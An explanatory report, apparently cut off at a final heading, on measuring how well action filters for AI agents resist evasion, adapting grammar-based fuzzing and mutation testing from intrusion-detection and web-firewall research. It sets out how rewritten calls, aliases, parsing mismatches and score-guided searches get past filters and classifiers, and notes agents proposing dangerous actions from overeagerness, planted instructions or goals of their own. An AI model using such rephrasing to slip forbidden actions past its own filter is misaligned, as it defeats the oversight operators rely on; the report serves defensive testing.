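# Measuring the evasion resistance of AI agent action filters with grammar-based fuzzing and mutation testing

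## What is an action filter, and what counts as evading it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions, such as running a command, changing a record or sending a message. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, and the surrounding software carries it out. Some tool calls do irreversible damage, so many developers add an *action filter*, which receives each call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a reviewer. Researchers also call it a guard, a guardrail, a gate or a permission layer.

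A harmful action can usually be written in many ways. A filter may block a deletion written one way but allow it written another way, and a test that tries only the familiar form will miss this. Engineers who test intrusion detection systems and web application firewalls have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years. Two software testing techniques can measure it: *grammar-based fuzzing*, which generates many differently written inputs from a set of rules, and *mutation testing*, which plants faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them.

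### Where the filter sits

Suppose a warehouse runs an agent with one tool, ship(item, place), and one rule forbids shipping anything to Depot 7. A clerk asks the agent to send paint to the front shop. The agent writes the call ship(paint, front shop), and the surrounding software holds it until the filter returns a verdict. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) splits the filter's job between an enforcement point, which intercepts the call, and a decision point, which evaluates it against the policy.

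An action filter must decide using only what is available before the call runs. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a guard that receives the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the visible state of the environment and the tool's description, but not the outcome. The filter must predict from text whether, for example, a call will get paint delivered to Depot 7. Evasion exploits the difference between what the text suggests and what the call does.

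The simplest filters block any call whose text matches a list of patterns, which are strings or templates for strings that harmful calls tend to contain. For the warehouse, a single rule that blocks any call containing "Depot 7" is enough. Such lists are fast and easy to audit, but they also block harmless calls that share the text, such as one that sends a "Depot 7 closed" sign to the front shop. Yang (2026) argues in *AgentTrust* that for some threats no pattern can avoid this problem, because any pattern that matches the attack must also match its harmless counterpart. That seems right when the two calls are identical and only their purpose differs, but too strong when they differ in an argument that software could look up.

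Rule engines split the call into its parts (tool, item, place) and evaluate conditions on each. In *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into such conditions, a rule consists of a type, the tools it applies to, a named condition and the policy sentence behind it. The warehouse rule would have the type FORBIDDEN, apply to ship, and hold the condition that the place is Depot 7. The sign can now be shipped. But how well the rule resists evasion depends heavily on how the program tests "the place is Depot 7". If it compares the argument with a stored name, a call that uses another name for the same building gets past the rule. If it first finds the place in the warehouse's database and compares record numbers, the rule catches any name the database lists for that building.

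Classifiers built on language models take a policy written in prose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that judges the calls of its coding agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to allow a bad call. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer on each call, then checks only the flagged calls in a slower pass with written reasoning. A classifier like this may well connect "the one by the harbour" with Depot 7 although nobody listed the phrase, but it may also miss the connection, and there is no list to inspect to find out which. Developers also combine different kinds of filter. The first version of Yang's *AgentTrust*, for example, uses text patterns, policy rules and an optional language-model judge.

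Verdict names also vary. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, uses allow, prompt and deny for allow, refer and block. Sigdel and Baral add a verdict that alters the call before it runs. Shang and colleagues use five grades of intervention, and only the highest stops the call in their main evaluation. For measurement, the useful distinction is whether the call runs without anyone else's consent. If it does, the verdict was "allow", even if the filter attached a warning.

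### When is a call an evasion?

Let E(a) be the effect of running call a from a fixed starting state, and let B be the set of effects that the policy forbids. Then call a *evades* filter F if

F(a) = allow, and E(a) is in B.

To count as an evasion, a call must pass the filter and also have the forbidden effect when it runs. If a tester rewrites a forbidden call and the filter allows it, but the warehouse software rejects it as invalid, nothing has reached Depot 7 and the call is not an evasion. The definition includes the starting state because a call that was harmless on Monday can be forbidden on Tuesday if an inspector has since condemned the floor. Shang and colleagues also account for state. In their setting, a call violates the policy if it uses a tool or touches a resource that is not permitted, or if it fails a condition on its arguments and the current state.

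The forbidden set B must be defined independently of the filter. If the warehouse defined B as "whatever the filter's rules match", no call could evade the filter, and every filter would score perfectly, including an empty one. B should instead be defined by a rule about the world (no goods arrive at Depot 7), which the filter is one attempt to enforce.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses 45 rules for customer-service agents in a language that allows mathematical proof, and proves that its filter admits a call only if the rules permit it. Without the filter, agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid; with it, they executed none. The evasion rate against the formal rules is therefore zero, provided that every consequential call passes through the filter and that the filter's information about the environment is accurate. However, a language model that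 judged the same agents by the benchmark's full written policy still flagged 5.6% of episodes, down from 9.7% without the filter. The judge makes mistakes, so some of these flags may be wrong, but the formal rules cover only part of the written policy, and the proof does not rule out violations of the rest.

Whether a harmful call in that remainder is an evasion depends on which document defines B. If the written policy does, a call that breaks it and passes the filter is an evasion. If the formal rules do, the same call exposes a *policy gap*, meaning that the filter applied the rules correctly but the rules didn't forbid the effect. For example, the warehouse agent could send all the paint to the wrong customer, which no rule about Depot 7 covers. Closing a policy gap requires a better policy, and testing the filter with more spellings won't help.

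Evasion also differs from persuading an agent to propose something harmful. Shang and colleagues ran an agent on requests designed to produce violations. Violating calls ran in 98.5% of episodes when the agent had not received the policy and in 14.8% when it had. Neither case included a separate filter, so both figures describe the agent. To measure guards, they gave every guard the same fixed set of proposed calls. Their best trained guard let at least one violating call run in 8.2% of episodes.

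An end-to-end attack rate combines how often the agent proposes a forbidden call with how often the filter allows it. If an agent proposes a forbidden call in 2% of attempts and the filter allows every one, the attack success rate is only 2%, even though the filter is useless. The definition of evasion therefore leaves out who wrote the call and why. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action (overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions planted by an attacker, a goal of its own), and its defence against all four is to block the action.

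### Two rates

The *evasion rate* is the share of valid harmful test calls that the filter allows, given a stated method of generating them. A call is valid if someone has confirmed that it has the forbidden effect. Papers also report this quantity, or a similar one, as a false negative rate, a miss rate or an attack success rate. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless calls that the filter does not allow.

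Neither the evasion rate nor the false positive rate is very informative alone, since a filter that blocks everything has an evasion rate of zero. Sigdel and Baral measured the trade-off in 225 simulated runs with increasingly strict policies. Checking only that calls were well-formed, or only which tools they used, prevented none of the unsafe actions the experimenters injected. Adding budgets and conditions on the arguments prevented 60%, and requiring approval for risky calls raised this to 68%. As the policies became stricter, the false positive rate rose from zero to 6.7%, and the share of tasks that finished properly fell from 36% to 7%. Anthropic's two-pass classifier shows the same trade-off. The quick pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions. Adding the slower pass reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

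A harmful call that the filter refers to a reviewer does not count as an evasion here, and a harmless one counts as a false positive. This is generous to filters that refer many calls, because it assumes the reviewer is reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that appeared in their approval prompts, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

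The miss rate also depends on whether calls or episodes are counted. Shang and colleagues' guard flagged 96.8% of violating calls, which suggests a miss rate of about 3% if every flagged call is treated as caught. The 8.2% mentioned earlier is higher because it counts whole episodes, and an episode counts as a failure if one violating call runs, even if the guard blocks the next one.

### One filter, several scores

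Back to the warehouse. Say that Depot 7 has three names in the database, that the warehouse stocks four items, and that the tool accepts its arguments in either order. A *grammar* can describe every forbidden call at once:

```
<call>  ::= ship(item=<item>, place=<depot>)
          | ship(place=<depot>, item=<item>)
<item>  ::= paint | rope | lamps | tiles
<depot> ::= Depot 7 | Harbour Depot | HD7
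```

Each line is a rewriting rule. The symbol on the left can become any of the alternatives on the right, which are separated by vertical bars. As The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars* explains, a generator begins with the start symbol, here `<call>`, and keeps replacing symbols with randomly chosen alternatives until no symbols are left to replace, so its output is always well-formed. This grammar yields 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 calls, all forbidden.

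*Fuzzing* means testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Zeller, in *Grammars for Mutation Testing*, traces grammar-based fuzzing to 1972, when Purdom generated inputs to test parsers, and testing everyday software with random inputs to Miller and colleagues in 1990. Fuzzers traditionally look for crashes, which are easy to detect. A filter that wrongly allows a call does not crash, so the tester also needs a way to establish what each call would have done. This is easy for 24 calls, and the tester can check them all. Realistic grammars contain rules that refer back to themselves and so generate infinitely many inputs, of which the tester can only check a sample.

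Suppose a filter's blocklist contains only the name "Depot 7", and the filter checks the place argument whichever order the arguments come in. It blocks the 8 calls with that name and allows the other 16, so the evasion rate is 16/24, or 67%.

That figure assumes that all 24 calls are equally likely. If the generator picks the listed name 90% of the time, perhaps because it imitates the shipping log, the evasion rate for the same filter is 10%. The rate here is one minus the probability of the listed name, so it can take any value depending on the generator.

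This can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose the grammar's author had written the depot rule in two steps, first choosing between "Depot 7" and `<alias>`, then replacing `<alias>` with one of the other two names. The grammar would still produce the same 24 calls, and the generator would still choose evenly at every step. But it would pick "Depot 7" half the time, and the evasion rate would be 50%.

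In *Inputs from Hell*, Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues (2018) used this sensitivity to generate test inputs. They counted how often each alternative of a grammar occurs in sample files, then generated new files with either those frequencies or inverted ones, which make rare alternatives common. To invert the frequencies, they weighted each alternative by one over its frequency and rescaled the weights to sum to one. If the listed name makes up 90% of the names in the warehouse log and the other two make up 5% each, inversion gives the listed name a probability of 2.7%, and the evasion rate is 97%. *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) uses plain random, learned and inverted generators as baselines, so a tester using standard tools today could get very different scores for the warehouse filter depending on the generator.

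| How the generator picks the depot's name | Chance of the listed name | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies from the shipping log | 90% | 10% |
| Even choice, grammar in two steps | 50% | 50% |
| Even choice among three names | 33% | 67% |
| Inverted frequencies from the log | 2.7% | 97% |

None of these is the true rate, because each can be interpreted only with the generator that produced it. The log-based 10% is a fair forecast for an agent that errs by accident and writes names the way the staff do. Someone trying to get past the filter needs only one name that works, so even the 10% is irrelevant to them.

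The same pattern appears in published figures. Anthropic's full two-pass classifier missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company, even though many of the synthetic attempts were disguised. Anthropic reports that a later version of the classifier missed 7% of another synthetic set, which was adversarial, and warns readers not to take this as the miss rate on real traffic.

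### Changing the attack and changing the filter

"Mutation" has two meanings in this field. An *input mutant*, which is used to test the filter, is a known attack that a tester has rewritten to look different while keeping its effect. For example, changing the name or the argument order in the call that ships paint to "Depot 7" gives five input mutants, each of which still sends paint to the depot.

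A *filter mutant* is a copy of the filter with one deliberate fault, used to check whether the test suite detects that fault. The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation Analysis* describes this procedure as fuzzing the test suite, which should pass the original program and fail every faulty copy. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite detects, excluding any that behave exactly like the original. "Mutant" can also mean a rewritten attack, as in *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, where Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004) said that their rewritten attacks were not mutation testing.

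Suppose the warehouse tests its filter with a suite of four calls, one per item, each with the item first and "Depot 7" as the place. The filter blocks all four. The warehouse then plants a different fault in each of three copies of the filter. The first copy has an empty list, the second checks only calls that put the item first, and the third blocks every shipment. The suite detects the first fault, because that copy allows all four calls, but misses the other two, for a mutation score of one in three. Adding a forbidden call with the place first detects the second fault, and adding a harmless shipment to the front shop detects the third. The suite now detects all three faults, but the original filter still allows 16 of the 24 forbidden calls.

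## What did rewritten attacks show about intrusion detection signatures?

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or network and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Most rely on *signatures*, which describe known attacks, often by a string in the attack's traffic and conditions on where the string appears. (The main alternative, anomaly detection, models normal activity and raises alerts on departures from it.) A list of signatures works much like the warehouse's blocklist, and a missed attack is equivalent to the filter returning "allow". However, an action filter can stop a call, whereas a network detector usually receives a copy of the traffic and can only report an attack.

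A network detector receives packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and must predict, rather than observe, how the destination machine will process them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that packets contain too little information for this prediction. Two machines can treat the same malformed packet differently. Even a detector with a record of every machine's operating system cannot determine when a machine has run out of memory and is discarding packets.

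Ptacek and Newsham describe two kinds of mismatch. In insertion, the detector accepts data that the target rejects. In evasion, a term they use more narrowly than this report does, the target accepts data that the detector rejects. In both cases the detector searches a different text from the one the target assembles, so a more carefully written signature does not help. The warehouse has the same problem when its filter treats "HD7" as an unknown place and its database treats it as Depot 7.

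Ptacek and Newsham sent variations of one well-known web attack past four intrusion detection products, each of which detected the plain version. As a control, the target machine printed the data it received in most of the 27 tests, which showed whether the complete attack had arrived. They found ways past every product. None detected the attack in any test where it arrived in fragments. One product could reassemble fragments, but its pattern matching still failed on requests delivered that way.

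Ptacek and Newsham warned against treating the number of failed tests as a score. Seven of the 27 tests used fragments, so a product whose only weakness was handling fragments could fail more tests than a product with three unrelated weaknesses.

### Tests made from another detector's signatures

Since a signature describes what an attack looks like, a tester can use it to generate traffic that resembles the attack. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003), in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator*, proposed generating traffic from each detector's signatures in a group and testing the others with it. They asked three vendors for their signatures and offered to sign non-disclosure agreements, but all three refused. They could therefore test in only one direction, using signatures from Snort, a widely used open-source detector, to generate traffic for Symantec's commercial Net Prowler.

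Of Snort's 1,243 signatures, 949 yielded traffic that reliably made Snort raise the corresponding alert. Net Prowler raised alerts on an average of 10.7% of the same traffic. The packets matched signatures but exploited no weakness, so every alert was strictly speaking a false positive, and the roughly 89% without alerts were not missed attacks. Net Prowler may have raised no alert because it distinguished the imitation from an attack, or because it had no signature for the attack.

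Mutz and colleagues ran seven real attacks alongside their imitations to find the explanation. Snort raised alerts on all fourteen. Net Prowler missed five of the seven real attacks, which suggests that it mostly lacked the signatures. It detected one other attack but raised no alert on the imitation, so in that case it was probably better than Snort at telling them apart. Seven attacks are too few to show how common each explanation is, and some of them couldn't succeed because they targeted software that the victim machine didn't have.

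Snort's perfect result on the 949 signatures doesn't measure its quality, because the researchers kept those signatures for the very reason that Snort responded to them correctly. Defining harm as whatever the filter's rules match is circular in the same way.

Mutz and colleagues left out another 106 signatures because they produced traffic that Snort attributed to a different signature, often because two signatures overlapped and Snort reported only the first match. They then showed that a serious attack could appear in Snort's output as a minor event if it also matched a low-priority signature. A test that only counted alerts would have recorded this as a detection, but an operator who reads only the severe alerts would have missed the attack.

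### Rewriting attacks that work

In a 2004 study, Vigna and colleagues chose ten public attacks against Linux, Windows and OpenBSD machines and wrote a *template* for each, a program that prepares the victim machine, carries out the attack, checks whether it succeeded and cleans up. Each template used a selection of *mutation operators*, each of which rewrites one aspect of an attack and is meant to preserve its effect.

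The operators worked at three layers. Network-layer operators changed how the network carried and divided the traffic, application-layer operators changed the form of the exchange with the attacked service, and exploit-layer operators changed the attack's own content, such as its encoding. Network-layer operators work regardless of the attack's content, so the tool could easily combine them with changes at the other layers.

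A number called a seed determined every random choice, so the same template and seed always produced the same input mutant. A vendor can therefore reproduce a reported failure exactly and check whether the next version fixes it.

The tool ran the mutants against machines with the vulnerable software installed, while Snort and a commercial detector, RealSecure, monitored a network with no other traffic. An *oracle*, a procedure for checking whether an attack worked, typically looked for a message or file that only a successful attack would produce. The researchers discarded the mutants that failed this check, matched the rest to the detectors' alerts, and counted each successful attack without a matching alert as an evasion.

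Both detectors caught all ten original attacks, so a test that used only those would have given each a perfect score. The tool then found mutants of six attacks that evaded Snort and mutants of nine that evaded RealSecure. The nine included all six that evaded Snort, leaving only one attack for which the tool found no mutant that evaded either detector.

NSS, a testing company, had earlier concluded that both products were quite resistant to evasion. It tested similar versions and applied many of the same techniques, but by hand. Vigna and colleagues attribute their different result to automation, which can try combinations that nobody would try manually. That is plausible, but the automated test was also much harder to pass than a short list of manual trials, because it could try thousands of mutants and needed only one to evade detection.

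Most of the successful techniques were already well known. One public tool had used a certain kind of rewriting since 2000, and both detectors handled the form it produced but failed on other forms of the same kind. The vendors seem to have dealt only with the published example. Vigna and colleagues suggest a similar reason for narrow signatures in general: vendors have to release them quickly after a new attack appears and may describe only the one exploit that everybody has seen.

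The results of six and nine out of ten are not evasion rates. The tool stopped testing an attack once it had found one evading mutant, so they give the share of attacks for which it found any. This depends on how many mutants it could try, and the limit ranged from about a hundred for some attacks to several hundred thousand for others. Suppose that a signature misses one mutant in a thousand, and that the tool chooses mutants independently. The chance of at least one miss in n tries is then

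1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 100 tries and more than 99.9% for 10,000. The same signature would usually pass the short test and almost always fail the long one.

The researchers chose the attacks partly for how much they could be rewritten, which may also have raised the numbers. They don't claim to cover all possible variations, and they advise against ranking the two products on these results. They also left false positives out of the study.

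Balzarotti, one of the three researchers, later tested a third detector, Bro, and the tool again evaded most of the signatures. In his doctoral thesis, *Testing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2006), he argues that existing test methods were inadequate because they measured whether a detector recognised different attacks, not whether it recognised different versions of the same attack.

Vigna and colleagues distinguished their method from mutation testing because they changed the procedure that generates the attacks and never modified the detector. They considered the objection that one could regard the detector as the test suite and the attacks as the programs under test. They replied that even then, mutation testing introduces faults, whereas their operators have to leave the attack working. The reply seems right, which means that although their results show that the detectors missed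 attacks, they can't show how many faults in a detector the same attacks would reveal.

### Choosing tests by observing the detector

Combining operators can produce more mutants than anyone can run. Ten operators with ten settings each give 10¹⁰ combinations, and most of them may be redundant. For example, if a signature checks only the address in a web request, two mutants that differ only elsewhere in the request test the same thing.

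Kruegel, Balzarotti and colleagues (2007), in *Improving Signature Testing Through Dynamic Data Flow Analysis*, reduced this waste by tracing the detector's program. They ran the original attack and followed each incoming byte, instruction by instruction, to find out whether it influenced a decision. The trace often also revealed the value or string the detector was matching against. The test generator then dropped every operator that did not change the relevant bytes. It simulated the remaining operators one setting at a time and dropped the settings whose output would still match. For ten operators with ten settings each, this takes at most 100 simulations.

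For one attack on a web server, the unguided generator produced tens of millions of mutants. Restricting it to the bytes the detector used left a few hundred, and accounting for the detector's comparisons reduced the number further. In a second case, knowing which bytes were relevant helped little because most of the operators already changed that part of the request, but knowing which string the detector searched for reduced the suite to five mutants. In every experiment, the first mutant the researchers ran from the reduced suite compromised the target and evaded the detector.

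So guidance reduced the candidates from tens of millions to a few hundred or fewer, and the number of tests needed to one. It's less clear how much work this saved, because an unguided search might not have to try many of the tens of millions of mutants. If one mutant in fifty evaded the detector, random choice would find one after about fifty tries on average. Kruegel and colleagues don't report how long an unguided search took on the same signatures.

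Kruegel and colleagues also ran few experiments. They evaded five signatures on two detectors, and only one was a vendor's secret signature. The other four were public Snort signatures or ones the researchers loaded into the commercial product themselves. Complex signatures still needed manual work before the generator could use them.

This is an early example of an *adaptive test*, in which the tester chooses cases based on the filter's design or its verdicts. The share of its mutants that evade the detector is a poor measure of how often ordinary attacks would, because the generator has already removed most of the mutants that the detector would catch. Such a test is better for finding out whether someone who can study the detector will find a way past it. In this study, that person would need a running copy of the detector and a way to trace it.

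Random or guided choice does not determine how many of the possible variations the operators can reach. Rubin, Jha and Miller, as summarised by Kruegel and colleagues, call a mutation algorithm complete for a set of rewriting rules if it can generate every version of the attack that those rules allow. There may be infinitely many such versions, so Rubin, Jha and Miller limited the size of the mutants. A complete algorithm can still miss variations, because an attacker can use one that no rule describes.

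### Ordinary traffic and the DARPA evaluations

None of these studies measured how often the detectors raised alerts on ordinary traffic. Measuring this requires harmless traffic similar to what a detector will process in use. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made the largest early attempt to provide it, when it compared research detectors in 1998 and 1999 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Real traffic is private, so the laboratory simulated the network of a fictional air force base and injected about 300 attacks into ten weeks of synthetic data.

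In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) criticised the evaluations, mainly the first, starting with the background traffic. Every false alarm should come from that traffic, so the false alarm results are only as good as the simulation. The laboratory said its traffic resembled that of real bases, but it published few details and no evidence that detectors would raise false alarms at similar rates on both. Real networks also carry a lot of strange but harmless data, much of it from faulty software, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it.

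The simulated network carried very little traffic, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days McHugh checked. A single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, so the amount of traffic directly affected its results. McHugh estimated that the same detectors might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day on a network carrying megabits per second.

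The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The evaluation data contained 64 probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, and 247 other attacks, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity in practice. A detector that caught every probe and nothing else would detect 21% of the attacks in this set, but most of the attacks on a real network. The evaluators' choice of attacks affects the score, just as the choice of generator did for the warehouse filter.

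McHugh also noticed that 45 of the attacks in the test phase targeted the same machine, and that most of the simulated machines received nothing worse than probes. A team could have reduced its false alarms by monitoring only the few targeted machines. The rules seemed to permit this, though McHugh accused nobody of doing it.

These objections show that the evaluators had not validated their data, but not that their results were wrong. McHugh accepts this, answering "Perhaps and perhaps not" to the question of whether the artificial setting mattered. In McHugh's view, the burden of proof lay with the evaluators, who could have run a pilot study comparing real and synthetic traffic.

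Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server. They found signs of simulation artefacts that could let an anomaly detector recognise attacks for reasons unrelated to the attacks themselves. They then ran five anomaly detection algorithms on the simulated traffic, alone and mixed with real traffic. The algorithms detected fewer attacks in the mixed traffic, but the reasons for the detections were more plausible.

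## What has grammar-based testing of web application firewalls found?

A web application firewall receives every request to a website before the website's own software does, and either forwards or blocks it. It can therefore stop an attack, like an action filter and unlike most network detectors. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical rule as naming a part of the request, a text to look for there, and an action to take if the text appears. The action is usually to block the request, but some firewalls can instead make the visitor solve a puzzle first, which is a little like referring a call to a reviewer.

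Most of the research concerns *SQL injection*. Many websites build database commands by inserting a visitor's input into prepared text in SQL, the standard database language. If the website doesn't check the input, a visitor can enter a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it as part of the command. A firewall checks the input before other programs interpret it, and they may interpret it differently. People can write the same SQL command with different spelling, spacing, comments and encoding, so a firewall that searches for particular strings has the warehouse's problem on a much larger scale.

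The methods for testing firewalls should carry over to action filters better than the evasion rates do, because the two kinds of filter work differently. A tool call often arrives already divided into a tool and named arguments, whereas a firewall has to parse the request itself and may do so wrongly. A tool call loses this advantage when one of its arguments is itself a program, such as a database query. An action filter may also be a language model that receives the user's request as context, whereas firewalls mostly match patterns, sometimes with the help of a small classifier.

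### Searching with only a yes or no

*A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls* (Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) presents a grammar of SQL injection attacks based on published examples. The paper's simplest generator builds each attack by choosing randomly among the grammar's alternatives, weighting each alternative by the number of further rules beneath it. This weighting partly corrects the kind of imbalance that made the two-step warehouse grammar produce "Depot 7" half the time.

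Random generation is inefficient against a firewall that blocks nearly everything. A tester would like to start from the attacks that came closest to passing, but the firewall's verdict gives no indication of how close a blocked attack came. Appelt and colleagues' tool, ML-Driven, estimates this from earlier verdicts in four steps:

1. It sends random attacks to the firewall and records which pieces of the grammar each one contains and whether it passed.
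2. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the pieces, to predict how likely an attack is to pass.
3. It takes the most promising attacks and replaces one piece at a time with an alternative from the grammar, keeping whatever the tree associates with passing.
4. It sends the new attacks, 4,000 per round, to the firewall, retrains the tree on the verdicts and returns to step 3.

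For the warehouse filter, the tree would need to check only whether the call contains "Depot 7". The tool would then avoid that name, vary the item and the argument order, and soon find all 16 calls that pass.

The researchers first tested ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, using nine input fields from three web applications. They repeated each 175-minute run ten times. ML-Driven found roughly ten times as many distinct passing attacks as random generation. Two existing testing tools, one with 19 attacks per field and the other with about 3,270, found no passing attacks, so someone who relied on either tool would have concluded that the firewall blocked everything.

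They then tested a replica of a financial institution's firewall with 75 fields, for 500 minutes per run. Attacks passed in 29 of the 75 fields, and every method, including random generation, found at least one passing attack in each of the 29. Guidance increased the number of passing attacks but revealed no additional vulnerable fields. Random generation from a good grammar therefore did just as well here at identifying which fields an attacker could get through.

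In the two fields that accepted at most eight characters, random generation found more passing attacks than ML-Driven, about 40 compared with about 30. Few attacks both fit in these fields and passed the firewall, so the training data contained only 15 to 30 passing examples and up to 6,000 blocked ones. A decision tree can be more than 99% accurate on such data by always predicting "blocked", but this gives the search no guidance, and retraining the tree still takes time. In fields that accepted longer inputs, the best version of ML-Driven beat the next best method by at most about 30%.

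These comparisons depend on measuring the test budget in minutes. The replica responded in 11 to 17 milliseconds, compared with 180 to 855 for the real system. Faster responses favour random generation because it takes little time to choose each test, so Appelt and colleagues adjusted the times to match the real system's response times. Using a fixed number of tests would also have been reasonable, and might have changed the gaps between methods again.

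The decision tree also helps repair the firewall, because it groups hundreds of attacks that got through by their shared features. In one run against the financial institution's firewall, the first round produced one pattern for attacks containing a particular SQL keyword. By the fifth round there were eight, and most described attacks that a repair based on the first pattern would have missed. A broader rule may also block more harmless requests, so in related work the researchers searched for repairs that balance blocking attacks against allowing harmless requests.

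### Searching with a score

A learned classifier often returns a confidence score as well as a verdict, which makes evasions much easier to find. *WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio, Costa and colleagues, 2020) starts with an attack that the classifier detects and randomly changes its spelling, spacing, comments and encoding. It keeps the versions that lower the classifier's confidence, changes the lowest-scoring one again, and repeats until the score falls below the blocking threshold.

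They trained nine classifiers, mostly on their own data, and report evading all of them. They also compared a single guided search with the best of 100 unguided searches, which applied the same changes without using the score. Unguided changes alone lowered the confidence of several classifiers. Four classifiers that represent a query as a graph of its parts resisted all 100 unguided searches but not the guided one.

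Every search started from the same attack, so the experiment shows that a guided search could find at least one way past each classifier, but not what share of attacks could be rewritten to pass. The method also needs the classifier's score, and many deployed firewalls return only a decision to block or allow.

Another weakness is that a large set of generated training inputs can contain far less variety than its size suggests once a filter discards most of the detail. Four of the classifiers count the kinds of symbols in a query and ignore the rest, which reduced 20,000 harmless training queries to 768 distinct examples and 20,000 attacks to 7,963.

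### Commercial firewalls

*AdvSQLi* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, 2024) tested seven firewalls: ModSecurity and those of AWS, F5, Cyber Security Cloud, Fortinet, Cloudflare and Wallarm. It took 1,000 attacks from each of two public collections and tried to rewrite every attack that a firewall blocked so that it would get through. The tool breaks each attack into a tree and uses a grammar to supply equivalent replacements for each part. The only feedback it needs from the firewall is whether the attack was blocked.

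The tool chooses among replacements by *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The search treats each partly rewritten attack as a branch and tries the branch with the highest value of

Q/n + c√(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the branch, Q is the total reward from those tries, N is the number of tries at the parent branch, and c sets how much to favour exploration. Suppose that c is 1 and that the search has made ten tries, nine on one branch with three successes and one on another with none. The first branch scores about 1.05 and the second about 2.15, so the search returns to the second, which it has barely explored.

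All seven firewalls allowed some rewritten attacks, with success rates ranging from under 10% to more than 99%. The request format made a large difference. For the first collection, ModSecurity allowed 11% to 12% of rewritten attacks in three request formats and 49% in the fourth. The researchers reported their findings to the vendors, three of which had mitigated the problems by publication, so some of the figures describe versions that no longer exist.

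The grammar seems to have mattered more than the search. Qu and colleagues also ran a version that combined replacements at random. Compared with that version, the tree search raised the success rate in one common request format from 71% to 82% against F5, from 20% to 21% against Cloudflare, and from 6% to 12% against ModSecurity. Only the ModSecurity gain was large in relative terms, and ModSecurity was the hardest firewall to get past.

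Their success rate leaves out attacks that needed no rewriting. If a firewall misses a share m of the plain attacks, and rewriting gets a share s of the others through, then the share that gets through in one form or the other is

m + (1 − m)s.

In another common request format, Cloudflare missed 47% of the plain attacks and Fortinet missed 9%. For the attacks they had blocked, the success rate of rewriting was 36% against Cloudflare and 53% against Fortinet. In total, 66% of attacks got past Cloudflare, either plain or rewritten, compared with 58% for Fortinet. This combined figure is closer to what a website owner would want to know, because the success rate only measures how well a firewall's existing detections survive rewriting.

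Qu and colleagues also attacked classifiers they trained themselves, and the results depended on the false positive rate they allowed. By rewriting attacks, they got 36% past one neural network when its threshold allowed 1% false positives, and 57% when it allowed 0.1%.

*WAFUzz* (Mao, Li and Yan, 2025) combines the same kind of search with grammars for SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which plants a malicious script in a web page. It reports using less than 1/22 as many queries as earlier tools, which is its clearer result. It also reports "protection failure rates" of 48.8% for SQL injection and 37.8% for cross-site scripting, and describes these as reductions that outperform WAF-A-MoLE and another tool. That is hard to interpret, because a better test would normally expose more failures.

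Other designs change how the tool learns from verdicts. *Ourboros* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which choices earn rewards. *AutoWAFuzzer* combines reinforcement learning with language models. According to the paper, earlier learned fuzzers adapt poorly to new rules because they rely on fixed training data.

### Changing everything except the attack

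When a firewall allows a rewritten attack, its rule may be too narrow or it may have misread the request. Akhavani and colleagues separated these two causes by leaving the attack text unchanged and varying only the request around it, such as the headers and the markers between the request's parts. They chose plain attack texts that all the firewalls blocked in an ordinary request. If a firewall then allowed the same text in an altered request, it had probably failed to find the text.

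The researchers wrote grammars for three request formats from the official internet standards and sent 373,670 requests through five firewalls (Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor, AWS and ModSecurity). The firewalls sat in front of seven popular web frameworks, the software websites use to read requests. A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the framework recovered the attack text from it. The researchers then removed every bypass that contained an unnecessary change, which left 1,207 in 24 classes. The paper's abstract lists AWS among the bypassed firewalls, but its results show no bypass for AWS.

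This is the mismatch that Ptacek and Newsham had described in network detectors, moved from packets to web requests.

Akhavani and colleagues' remedy is a program that rewrites each request into one strict form before it reaches the firewall, and rejects requests that don't follow the standards. When they tested it on 63 of the bypasses, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which a firewall then blocked. It also accepted all the valid requests they took from the test suites of three other projects. These results are encouraging, but the program handles only one of the three formats, and test suites may not contain the odd but harmless requests that real visitors send. An action filter could avoid the problem more simply if the filter and the tool used the same parsed copy of each call.

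To find out how widely the bypasses would apply, the researchers checked whether real websites accept the same form in either of two formats. More than 90% did, but this figure comes from a few dozen sites, because they excluded about half of the 100 password-reset pages they started with.

### Six scores for one filter

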